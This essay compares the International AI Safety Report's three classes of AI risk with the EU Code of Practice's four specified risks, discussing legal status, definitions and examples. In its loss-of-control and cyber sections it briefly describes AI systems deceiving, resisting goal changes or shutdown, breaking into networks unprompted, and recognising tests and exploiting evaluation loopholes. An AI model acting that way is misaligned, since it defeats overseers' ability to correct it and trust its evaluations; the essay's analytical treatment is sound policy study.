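# Comparing the International AI Safety Report's three classes of risk with the EU Code of Practice's four specified risks

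## What the two lists are and what "systemic risk" means in each

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) both list risks from advanced AI. They deal with general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Report has three broad classes of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

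The lists differ partly because the documents have different purposes. The International AI Safety Report summarizes research for governments, while the EU Code of Practice gives working instructions to a handful of companies. The lists also differ partly because both documents use the phrase "systemic risk" throughout but mean different things by it.

### The Report and its three classes

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The British government supplied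 much of the secretariat and owns the copyright, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that the experts had full discretion over the content.

The International AI Safety Report is intended for policymakers. It presents evidence but recommends no specific policies, in either the 2025 edition or the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It does not require companies to do anything.

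The executive summary of the 2025 edition defines the three classes. Malicious use means deliberately using general-purpose AI to cause harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. A malfunction is harm that the user did not intend, as when a chatbot's answer to a request for medical advice contains falsehoods.

The International AI Safety Report's third class, systemic risks, covers risks from the widespread deployment of AI that go "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models". Job loss is the clearest example. If general-purpose AI takes over a large share of office work, many people could lose their jobs even if every system works as intended and no user means any harm. Another example is dependence on a few suppliers. If hospitals and banks all run on the same few systems, a single bug could disrupt many of them at once.

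The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about: whether someone intended it, a system failed, or it built up from many uses together. Severity doesn't affect the sorting, so a single blackmail attempt and a biological attack both belong under malicious use.

The 2026 edition has the same three classes, but Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left several topics from the 2025 edition, such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, to other bodies. The number of entries fell from thirteen to eight, so the breadth of the Report's list depends on the edition.

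### The Code and its legal force

The Code exists because of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which imposes some duties on every provider of general-purpose models (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market). Article 55 imposes heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", and the Code explains in detail how to meet them. Nine independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* in three working groups. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, together with chapters on transparency and copyright written by other people.

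Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission explains that the Code creates no obligations of its own, and that a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that signs gets a simpler procedure, because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the Act with fines.

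Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. EU legislators took the same position a year later in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act. Under its recital 41, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, under which a company would be treated as compliant until someone proved otherwise. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have nonetheless judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

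The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so in practice it matters to few of the signatories. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine chairs and vice-chairs write that they assumed about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter when they drafted it.

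### The four specified risks

A company that signs the Code identifies risks in two ways. First, it lists what its model could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then works out which items count as systemic. Second, whatever is on that list, it must assess the four risks in Appendix 1.4. The Code defines them roughly as follows.

- CBRN: the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This covers at least the case where the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon or material to acquiring, releasing or using it.
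- Loss of control: the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible origins include goals that depart from what people intend or value, deception, resistance to having those goals changed, power-seeking, self-replication, self-improvement, and the autonomous building of other AI models.
- Cyber offence: the risk that a model enables large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The same two conditions recur here, a significantly lower barrier or a significantly greater impact, for instance because the model finds vulnerabilities and writes the code to exploit them automatically.
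- Harmful manipulation: the risk that a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, where the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The drafters single out conversations over many turns, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The qualifiers in the Code's four definitions exclude plenty of real harm, even where the subject is the same. A model that helps a teenager deface a school website has aided a cyber-attack, but hardly a "large-scale sophisticated" one. A chatbot that talks one customer into a bad purchase has manipulated someone, but not a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker.

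It is hard to tell how far outside, because Appendix 1.4 doesn't specify how much lower a barrier has to be for the change to be "significant", or how many people make a population "large". Each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk in a safety framework, and gives the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI) access to it. Two companies could read the same definition differently and both believe they had followed it.

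Unlike the Code's other three specified risks, loss of control is defined without a qualifier of scale. Read literally, the definition would cover a model that its developer could not reliably shut down, even if the model did only trivial harm, such as wasting electricity. Recital (i) of the Code partly addresses this problem. Under it, signatories resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

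The Code's drafters call the four risks "specified systemic risks". Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) point out, in a footnote to an early draft of *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, that some frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks, use "catastrophic risk" for dangers that go beyond harm to individuals. "Catastrophic" describes how much damage would follow, whereas "specified" means only that the drafters put these risks on a list that every signatory has to work through. A model can meet one of the definitions, say by significantly lowering a barrier, well before any catastrophe looks likely.

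### The people who worked on both

Two people who led the Report also helped to write the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Code's Working Group 3, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was one of its vice-chairs. Privitera had been lead writer of the Report's 2025 edition and advised Bengio during the planning of the 2026 edition. Work on the Code began with a plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while the 2025 Report was still being written, which continued until 5 December. Marietje Schaake, who chaired Working Group 4, was a senior adviser on both full editions of the Report, and Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office sat on the 2025 advisory panel as the EU's nominee.

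The two lists probably don't come from rival schools of thought. Bengio and Privitera published the International AI Safety Report's three classes of risk in January 2025 and put their names to the Code of Practice's four specified risks that July, presumably because they thought each list suited its purpose.

Choosing the Code's risks was mainly the task of a group other than Bengio's, so it would be a mistake to treat the list as the Report's findings in legal form. The group titles in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a copy of the feedback form for participants in the drafting, assign the identification and assessment of systemic risk to Working Group 2 and technical mitigation to Bengio's group. Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, and none of the three is among the named contributors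 to the 2025 Report. The drafters also had to stay within the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and they worked through more than 1,600 written submissions. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair.

Some people contributed to both documents, which matters mainly for how much weight to give their agreement. When both documents include a risk, such as cyber-attacks, that is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than if two groups of experts with no members in common had each identified it.

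### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" by three conditions that a risk must meet, set out in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions.

1. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Point 64 explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
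2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, through the businesses and products that build on the model.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code treat the first test in Article 3(65), which concerns capability at the frontier, as the core of the definition. In the Report, a systemic risk comes from widespread deployment and goes beyond the risks that any individual model's capabilities directly pose. The Report's third class therefore leaves out roughly what makes a risk systemic in Article 3(65).

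Suppose that millions of firms adopt cheap, middling models and cut their clerical staff. This is a clear example of systemic risk in the Report's sense, but it fails the first test in the EU definition because models well behind the frontier could cause it. Suppose instead that one new model, far more capable than the rest, could guide a small group through making a pathogen. This is malicious use in the Report but a systemic risk under the AI Act, even if few other people ever use the model.

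The EU sense of "systemic risk" can still include some of the risks in the Report's third class, but a harm does not qualify merely by being widespread. "Reach" is part of the Act's second test, and the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which carries the Act's explanatory text, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. The recital also mentions economic security, as does the Code in its examples for the open-ended search. A shock to employment that only the most advanced models could cause might well count as systemic in both the Report and the Code.

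The EU sense also shifts over time, because point 64 refers to whichever models are the most advanced. In two years, cheap models may pose a danger that only the best models pose today. That danger would then no longer be specific to the frontier, although the harm would be just as great. The Act uses training compute as a rough proxy for which models count. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Code's chairs warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years, far more than the group they had drafted for.

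In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the legal definition is too narrow. They ask why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since weaker ones can cause the same disruption. They also point out that the term took shape in finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. The focus there is on how the parts of the system interact.

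On that point the Report's usage is closer to the older one, especially where it discusses many institutions depending on the same few AI systems. It only partly matches, because mass unemployment is a grave social harm but not a chain of failures. Kasirzadeh was in the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition. EU legislators have so far not changed the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. When they amended the Act in July 2026, they changed one other definition in Article 3 and added two about company size.

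All four specified risks are systemic in the EU sense because the Code designates them as such, but none is systemic in the Report's sense. Both full editions of the Report place biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Neither edition has a separate entry for radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code includes in its CBRN risk. The chapter headed "Systemic risks" in the 2026 Report covers labour markets and human autonomy.

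## How the Report's entries line up with the Code's four risks

The 2025 edition of the Report divides the three classes into thirteen entries: four under malicious use, three under malfunctions and six under systemic risks. Only four have a counterpart among the Code's specified risks, three under malicious use and one, loss of control, under malfunctions.

The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has eight entries, four under malicious use and two in each of the other classes. The four that match the Code's risks are the same four that matched in January 2025. The matched share rose from under a third to half because the team dropped other entries when it confined the new edition to risks at the frontier, not because the Report moved towards the Code after July 2025.

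| Class in the Report | Entry in 2025 | Entry in 2026 | Specified risk in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | none |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | CBRN |
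| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | none |
| Malfunctions | Bias | – | none |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | none |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | – | none |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | – | none |
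| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | – | none |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | – | none |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | – | none |
| Systemic risks | – | Risks to human autonomy | none |

Entries that share a row deal with roughly the same subject, though the wording changed between editions. The 2025 edition also has a chapter on open-weight models, whose central components anyone can download. That chapter is not a fourteenth entry, because the Report treats openness as a factor in many risks rather than as a risk in itself. The Code similarly lists "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of risk.

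"None" in the last column means only that the Code doesn't oblige every signatory to assess the risk. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and Samwald and colleagues give examples, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, major accidents, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Most of the nine unmatched entries from 2025 are at least loosely related to one of these examples. Copyright is not, but a separate chapter of the Code covers it. The global divide in AI research has no obvious counterpart.

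### Why the lists cannot match one to one

The Report's classes are pathways by which harm comes about, while the Code's four risks are mainly kinds of severe harm. Their entries therefore don't match one to one, much as a list of fires sorted by cause (arson, faulty wiring, lightning) wouldn't match a list sorted by what burned (homes, factories, forests). An arsonist can burn down a home or a factory, and a home can burn for many reasons.

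Both documents mix pathways to harm with the harms themselves. The Report's classes are pathways, but most entries within them are names of harms or subjects, such as cyber offence or bias. A harm that could come about in several ways still gets one heading in one class, presumably under the pathway that worried the experts most. The Code treats pathways as background to the harms. In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of systemic risk, including the number and motivation of malicious actors, a lack of reliable performance, and the number of people who use the model, which correspond roughly to malicious use, malfunction and widespread deployment. Companies must also model each risk they identify, which according to the glossary means specifying the pathways through which it might materialise.

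Both documents include pathways and harms, but in opposite positions. The Report's contents page shows one pathway for each harm, while a company that follows the Code starts from the harm and has to work out the pathways itself.

### A database that codes cause and harm separately

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and elsewhere met the same problem on a larger scale when they tried to classify 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). They found that some frameworks sort risks by how, when or why they arise, while others sort them by the resulting hazards and harms. Specific harms often didn't fit the categories of cause, which were too broad to be much use alone.

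They solved this by coding the risks twice. The first scheme classifies risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The second classifies them by area of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. Some descriptions were too vague to code, but the team coded 86% of the risks by cause and 87% by domain. These figures come from the March 2026 version. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 risks at its release in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025.

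Across the whole database, 35% of risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest are unclear or mixed. The split is much less even for the subjects on the Code's list. In the subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 85% of risks are intentional and 3% are unintentional. For disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 89% are intentional. In the subdomain closest to loss of control, frameworks attribute 74% of risks to the AI system.

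These numbers count how often published frameworks describe a risk in a certain way, not how likely the risk is, so I don't think they settle whether weapons and cyberattacks belong under malicious use.

 

A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons also belongs to a domain called "Malicious actors & misuse", so the category itself partly implies intent. Accidents tend to fall under other subdomains. For instance, the team mentions laboratory leaks under "lack of capability or robustness". This helps to explain why only 3% of the weapons and cyber risks are coded as unintentional.

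Another subdomain, on AI systems with dangerous capabilities, is more helpful for comparing the two lists. It covers the ability to help develop weapons, attack computer systems and manipulate people. Slattery and colleagues write that such capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, AI systems with goals of their own, or a system failure, so the same harm can arise in more than one way.

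The team also coded the 2025 Report and found that it covers 11 of the 24 subdomains, compared with a median of 8 across all the documents. The Report's thirteen entries probably fall into only eleven subdomains because cyber offence shares one with biological and chemical attacks, and market concentration shares one with the research divide. The Code isn't among the 74 documents, but based on its definitions, its four risks would fall mainly into three subdomains, since CBRN and cyber offence would also share one.

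Chin (2025), a framework that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, also separates harm from cause. It describes each of six catastrophic risks, including CBRN threats and cyber offence, by seven attributes. Intent is one of these attributes, so the name of a risk doesn't indicate whether anyone meant it to happen.

### The grid

A table of the Report's three pathways against the Code's four risks has twelve cells. The Report's headings fill the same four cells in both editions. The other eight contain invented examples, in brackets.

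| Risk in the Code | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk (Report sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Biological and chemical attacks | (a model's error leads to the release of a pathogen) | (many laboratories rely on one safety tool with the same flaw) |
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | (an AI agent breaks into systems that nobody told it to attack) | (attackers everywhere adopt AI faster than hospitals and power companies) |
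| Loss of control | (someone deliberately releases a model built to resist shutdown) | Loss of control | (institutions hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back) |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulation of public opinion | (a chatbot trained to please its users ends up distorting their beliefs) | (millions of voters get their news from the same few assistants) |

The experts may have covered a subject even if its cell has no heading. Bengio discusses the slow adoption of AI defences by hospitals and small firms under the heading of cyber offence. The 2026 entry on human autonomy comes close to the last cell in the manipulation row. The gaps matter mostly to someone who uses the headings as a checklist. If a government department assigned one official to each heading, no official would be clearly responsible for considering unintended releases of pathogens.

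The twelve cells aren't equally important either. Some of the examples are far-fetched, and a heading for each would make the Report longer without giving policymakers much useful information.

### Weapons: a close fit with loose ends

The two documents describe much the same danger from weapons. The Report distinguishes novices, who typically have a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, from experts, who typically have a doctorate. AI could help novices make or obtain existing weapons, and help experts design more dangerous ones or make existing ones with less effort. This roughly matches the Code's two conditions, a lower barrier and a greater impact.

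The first difference is that the Code includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Report's headings leave out. Bengio explains at the start of the 2025 entry that AI is less likely to widen access to these weapons because their materials are hard to acquire. Materials for biological and chemical weapons are relatively easy to get, and information about them is widely available. That is a reason to spend fewer pages on radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Code's signatories still have to assess the risk, even if they conclude that it is low.

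The same passage covers a separate worry among some experts that giving AI systems authority over the launch of nuclear weapons could lead to critical errors or a loss of control. Nobody in that scenario uses AI to obtain a weapon, so it hardly belongs under malicious use, and the Report refers readers to its entries on reliability and loss of control. The Code's wording might cover it as a nuclear accident, although the definition seems aimed at the spread of weapons.

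The entries also don't fully line up on accidents. The Code covers "attacks or accidents", so the unintended release of a pathogen counts. The rest of the definition names only malicious actors, but that part begins with "This includes", and according to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. The Report's 2025 heading refers to attacks. Its 2026 heading refers more broadly to risks, but the entry is still in the malicious-use class.

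The documents also cover different models. The Report counts some scientific models as general-purpose AI, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. A biology model trained with much less computing power than the AI Act's threshold could fall outside the Code, even if it was good at designing toxins.

The evidence of danger has grown. In tests that Bengio cites, accuracy on questions about releasing biological weapons rose from 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 80% for its o1, released that September. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so this shows knowledge more than practical ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such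 weapons. This doesn't show that the models would help, but the Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data, so a company in that position could hardly treat the risk as absent.

### Cyber offence: the same name, a higher threshold

The 2025 entry and the Code's risk are both called "cyber offence", and their content overlaps heavily. Both cover finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and attacking critical infrastructure. Both also cover defence. Bengio finds it unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall, because a tool that finds flaws can also help fix them. Samwald and colleagues list the balance between offence and defence as a source of systemic risk.

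The main difference is that the Code sets a higher threshold. Its words "large-scale sophisticated" exclude ordinary cybercrime, which the Report includes because it covers attackers of varying skill and attacks on individuals and organisations as well as on infrastructure.

It is less clear whether the definition covers large numbers of simple attacks. Suppose a model lets thousands of unskilled people carry out simple attacks on small businesses. The total damage could be enormous, and the barrier to entry would have fallen, but no single attack would be sophisticated. Read strictly, the definition requires both scale and sophistication, so these attacks would not qualify. However, a company might follow the recitals' recommendation to read the definition in light of the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, and include them.

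Attacks without a human attacker are also hard to classify. The Code's definition of cyber offence doesn't mention accidents, but it doesn't require a malicious person either. If an AI agent broke into a network on its own initiative, a company could assess this as cyber offence, loss of control or both. In the Report, it would be a malfunction because no user intended it. Bengio lists gaining unauthorised access to digital systems among the capabilities that loss-of-control scenarios would probably require.

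Here too the evidence has moved from tests towards real events. On one set of tests from a competition run by two American research agencies, GPT-4o found 21% of the vulnerabilities and o1 found 79%. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, drawn from AI companies' security analyses. These indicated that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools to assist their operations. Companies mostly see only what people do with their products, so these analyses probably miss attackers who run downloaded models on their own machines.

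Tests for weapons and cyber-offence capabilities have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Models have also become considerably more capable since that edition of the Report appeared, so its findings probably understate what current models can do.

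### Three invented cases

Suppose a man with no scientific training wants to spread a disease and asks a chatbot for help growing a pathogen. The chatbot corrects his mistakes until his plan is workable. The Report lists this as malicious use, under biological and chemical risks. The Code covers it under CBRN if the model significantly lowers the barrier for people like him. A chatbot that only repeated textbook material would leave that barrier about the same.

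The two lists agree on this case, but for different reasons. If the man were only curious and had no wish to hurt anyone, his questions would no longer count as malicious use under the Report. The company's assessment under the Code would stay the same, because it concerns what the model could do for a malicious person.

In the second case, a researcher at a vaccine laboratory asks a model how to make a virus sample safe to handle. The model gives a wrong answer, the researcher trusts it, and the virus infects several colleagues and spreads outside. Nobody meant any harm, so in the Report this is a malfunction, and the nearest entry is reliability. The entry on biological and chemical risks doesn't fit because it is under malicious use. In the Code, the same event is a CBRN accident.

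The AI Act's definition of systemic risk complicates the Code's answer. It covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a wrong answer is a failure of capability, and a weaker model might have made the same mistake or a worse one. A company could reply that laboratories would only trust a highly capable model with such a question, which ties the accident to the most advanced models. Other frameworks avoid this difficulty by giving accidents their own category. The MIT AI Risk Repository describes one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that has four main types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks.

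The third case is a voice-cloning scam. A fraudster copies a young woman's voice from a video, telephones her grandfather, and persuades him to transfer his savings. The Report lists fraud through voice impersonation among the harms to individuals from fake content, but the scam doesn't fit any of the Code's four risks. Harmful manipulation must target a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker, and one pensioner is neither. The telephone call also isn't a large-scale sophisticated cyber-attack.

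The company would probably not identify it in its wider search for systemic risks either. The examples for that search include illegal and false content, but one theft has no significant impact on the EU market. Even if the fraudster called a hundred thousand pensioners, the company could argue that cheap, specialised software clones voices well enough, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

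Whether the Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers a voice-cloning fraud could depend on the victim. Bengio mentions frauds in which criminals persuaded bank executives to transfer millions of dollars. If a cloned voice instead deceived a finance minister into announcing a false policy, the definition could apply to that single call, because the target would be a high-stakes decision-maker.

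## The case for sorting risks by how harm comes about

The main argument for the Report's three classes is that the way a harm comes about largely determines who can prevent it. If a hospital loses access to its patient records for two days, the patients are equally badly off whatever the cause, but the remedies for different causes have little in common. Criminals might have used a chatbot to write the software that locked the files. The hospital's own AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might have deleted the records by mistake. Or every hospital in the country might use the same supplier, whose model stopped working everywhere at once.

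An AI company can hinder the criminals by refusing requests for malicious code, closing suspicious accounts and reserving its most capable tools for vetted customers. These measures would not have stopped the faulty agent, because nobody was using it with bad intent. Its developer needed to test it better, and the hospital should have required a person's approval before the agent deleted anything. When the whole country depends on one supplier, no hospital can fix the problem alone, but a health ministry can require backups or make sure that hospitals don't all buy from the same firm.

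Many of the mitigations in the Report follow this pattern. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering, limiting access to vetted users, and removing sexual content from training data as ways to combat fake sexual images. Bengio noted in 2025 that better methods for explaining a model's decisions could help with malfunctions including bias, factual errors and loss of control. Those problems differ enormously in scale, but a shared remedy is a good reason to discuss them together.

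If AI works well and puts people out of work, neither filters nor better engineering will help, and public policy matters more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reports that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, though the comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs.

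The pathway doesn't always show who should act. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it for malicious purposes, and the UN panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse of such a model as "almost none". Potential victims may then be best placed to act, by improving their own defences. Backups would have helped the hospital in all three cases, so the pathway is a better guide to preventing harm than to recovering from it.

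### Proven and unproven risks in the same class

The three classes group risks regardless of how strong the evidence for them is. Each contains harms that have already happened and others that may never happen. Under malicious use, fraud with cloned voices is well documented, and in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Biological attacks with AI's help belong to the same class but are much more speculative. Among malfunctions, false answers are an everyday nuisance, whereas Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

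Sorting risks by how harm comes about keeps the classes stable as evidence comes in. Cyber offence is a good example. The Report's interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminal groups were using AI in their operations. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that models had discovered many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on their own. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets.

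Cyber offence went from a largely speculative risk to a documented one in about two years, but it stayed in the malicious use category throughout. It would have had to change categories if risks had been sorted into proven and unproven.

The classes also let experts work together without agreeing on how likely each risk is. In the 2025 edition, Bengio reported that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because it could be so severe. They could hardly have agreed on where to rank it. Not needing such agreement is probably a considerable practical advantage for a document whose advisers come from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

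The drawback is that readers may assume a speculative risk is as well established as the documented one next to it. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by stating that including a risk does not necessarily imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires policy action.

### Where the three classes came from

The idea of sorting AI risks by how harm comes about is older than the Report. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe divided them into accidents, misuse and structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article on the law and security site Lawfare. They added structure because, according to the abstract on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, analysts had done a good job on intentional misuse and accidental failures, but some risks fit neither category. The abstract's examples are AI's potentially destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence and in cyber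 conflict.

Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles easy to find, a government might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to fire first. The AI would be working correctly, and the people who built it might only have wanted better surveillance. The danger would come from how the technology changed both governments' situation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, draws heavily on the same work and argues that dividing risks into accidents and misuse misses a great deal.

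The interim report of May 2024 has three classes very similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, under the names the Report still uses. Misuse corresponds to malicious use, accidents to malfunctions, and structure roughly to systemic risks. It is hard to establish whether Bengio's team took the division from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because by then it was common in discussions of AI risk. Dafoe and Whittlestone both informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but the team had settled on the classes long before then.

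The match is weakest for structure. Besides the three classes, the interim report has a separate group of "cross-cutting risk factors", which make several risks more likely or more severe. Some are technical, such as developers' poor understanding of how their models work, and others are societal, such as competitive pressure to release products quickly. Competitive pressure is a natural example of a structural cause, since it can lead well-meaning companies to cut corners. However, the report treats it as a factor behind other risks and uses the systemic class for the effects of widespread AI use.

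The full editions of the Report list competitive pressure among the challenges for risk management. Suppose a company skips a month of testing because a rival is about to launch, and its model then gives patients dangerous advice. Under the Report's classes, this is a malfunction. The Report discusses the competitive pressure that led to the skipped tests in another chapter, even though a rule that applied to both companies might have been the best way to prevent the harm.

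### Overlaps, and the smaller list of 2026

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their classes do not cover every risk and that a risk may belong to several. They present the scheme only as a structured way to analyse "different mechanisms of harm".

The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists privacy under systemic risks, but its examples overlap with the other two classes. The first is a model that leaks sensitive information from its training data, which sounds like a malfunction. Another is a malicious person who uses AI to infer private facts about someone from large amounts of data, which is misuse. Copyright also fits the systemic class poorly, because a company copies books to train a model before anyone has used it, so the possible infringement doesn't depend on widespread deployment.

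The systemic class in the 2025 edition seems to have been partly a place for topics that didn't fit elsewhere. The classes are more coherent in the 2026 edition, mainly because the Report covers less. The systemic class keeps only the entry on labour markets and adds one on human autonomy, and both are about the effects of very large numbers of people using AI.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for restricting the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. First, scientists understand these risks least, so policymakers face the hardest choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Second, other bodies were going to cover the broader concerns. The governments at the Bletchley summit had already made a similar distinction in their declaration, between particular dangers at the frontier, including misuse, control and cybersecurity, and AI's effects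 on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

The team didn't apply the new restriction very strictly. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but kept AI-generated fake content, even though Bengio and colleagues report that many of the tools for making it are free or cheap and require no technical expertise. A teenager who uses a free app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate is hardly using frontier AI. Leaving out such a serious and well-documented harm would be odd, but the same could be said of leaving out discrimination.

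### How the UN panel groups the subject

Bengio and colleagues expected the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, among other bodies, to cover the broader concerns. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025. Bengio, who also led the Report, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the second edition of the Report.

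The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
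- management, governance and reliability

These domains group risks by subject rather than by how harm comes about. The domain on security includes cyberattacks, loss of control, bias and electronic waste, which have very different causes. Work that reduced the risk of loss of control would probably not reduce electronic waste.

Grouping by subject, however, suits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has to cover opportunities as well as risks. The panel describes a programme in India that used AI to help screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. A scheme that sorts risks by how harm comes about has no place for such a benefit. Subjects also match government departments more closely, so a health minister can find the material on health without first working out whether a problem counts as a malfunction.

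The panel covers most of what Bengio and colleagues dropped. It discusses privacy under human rights, the environment under security, and bias in several places. One of its examples is machine translation into and out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, which has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In the Report's terms this is a malfunction, but the panel includes it in the domain on culture and autonomy because it is concerned there that AI serves most languages badly.

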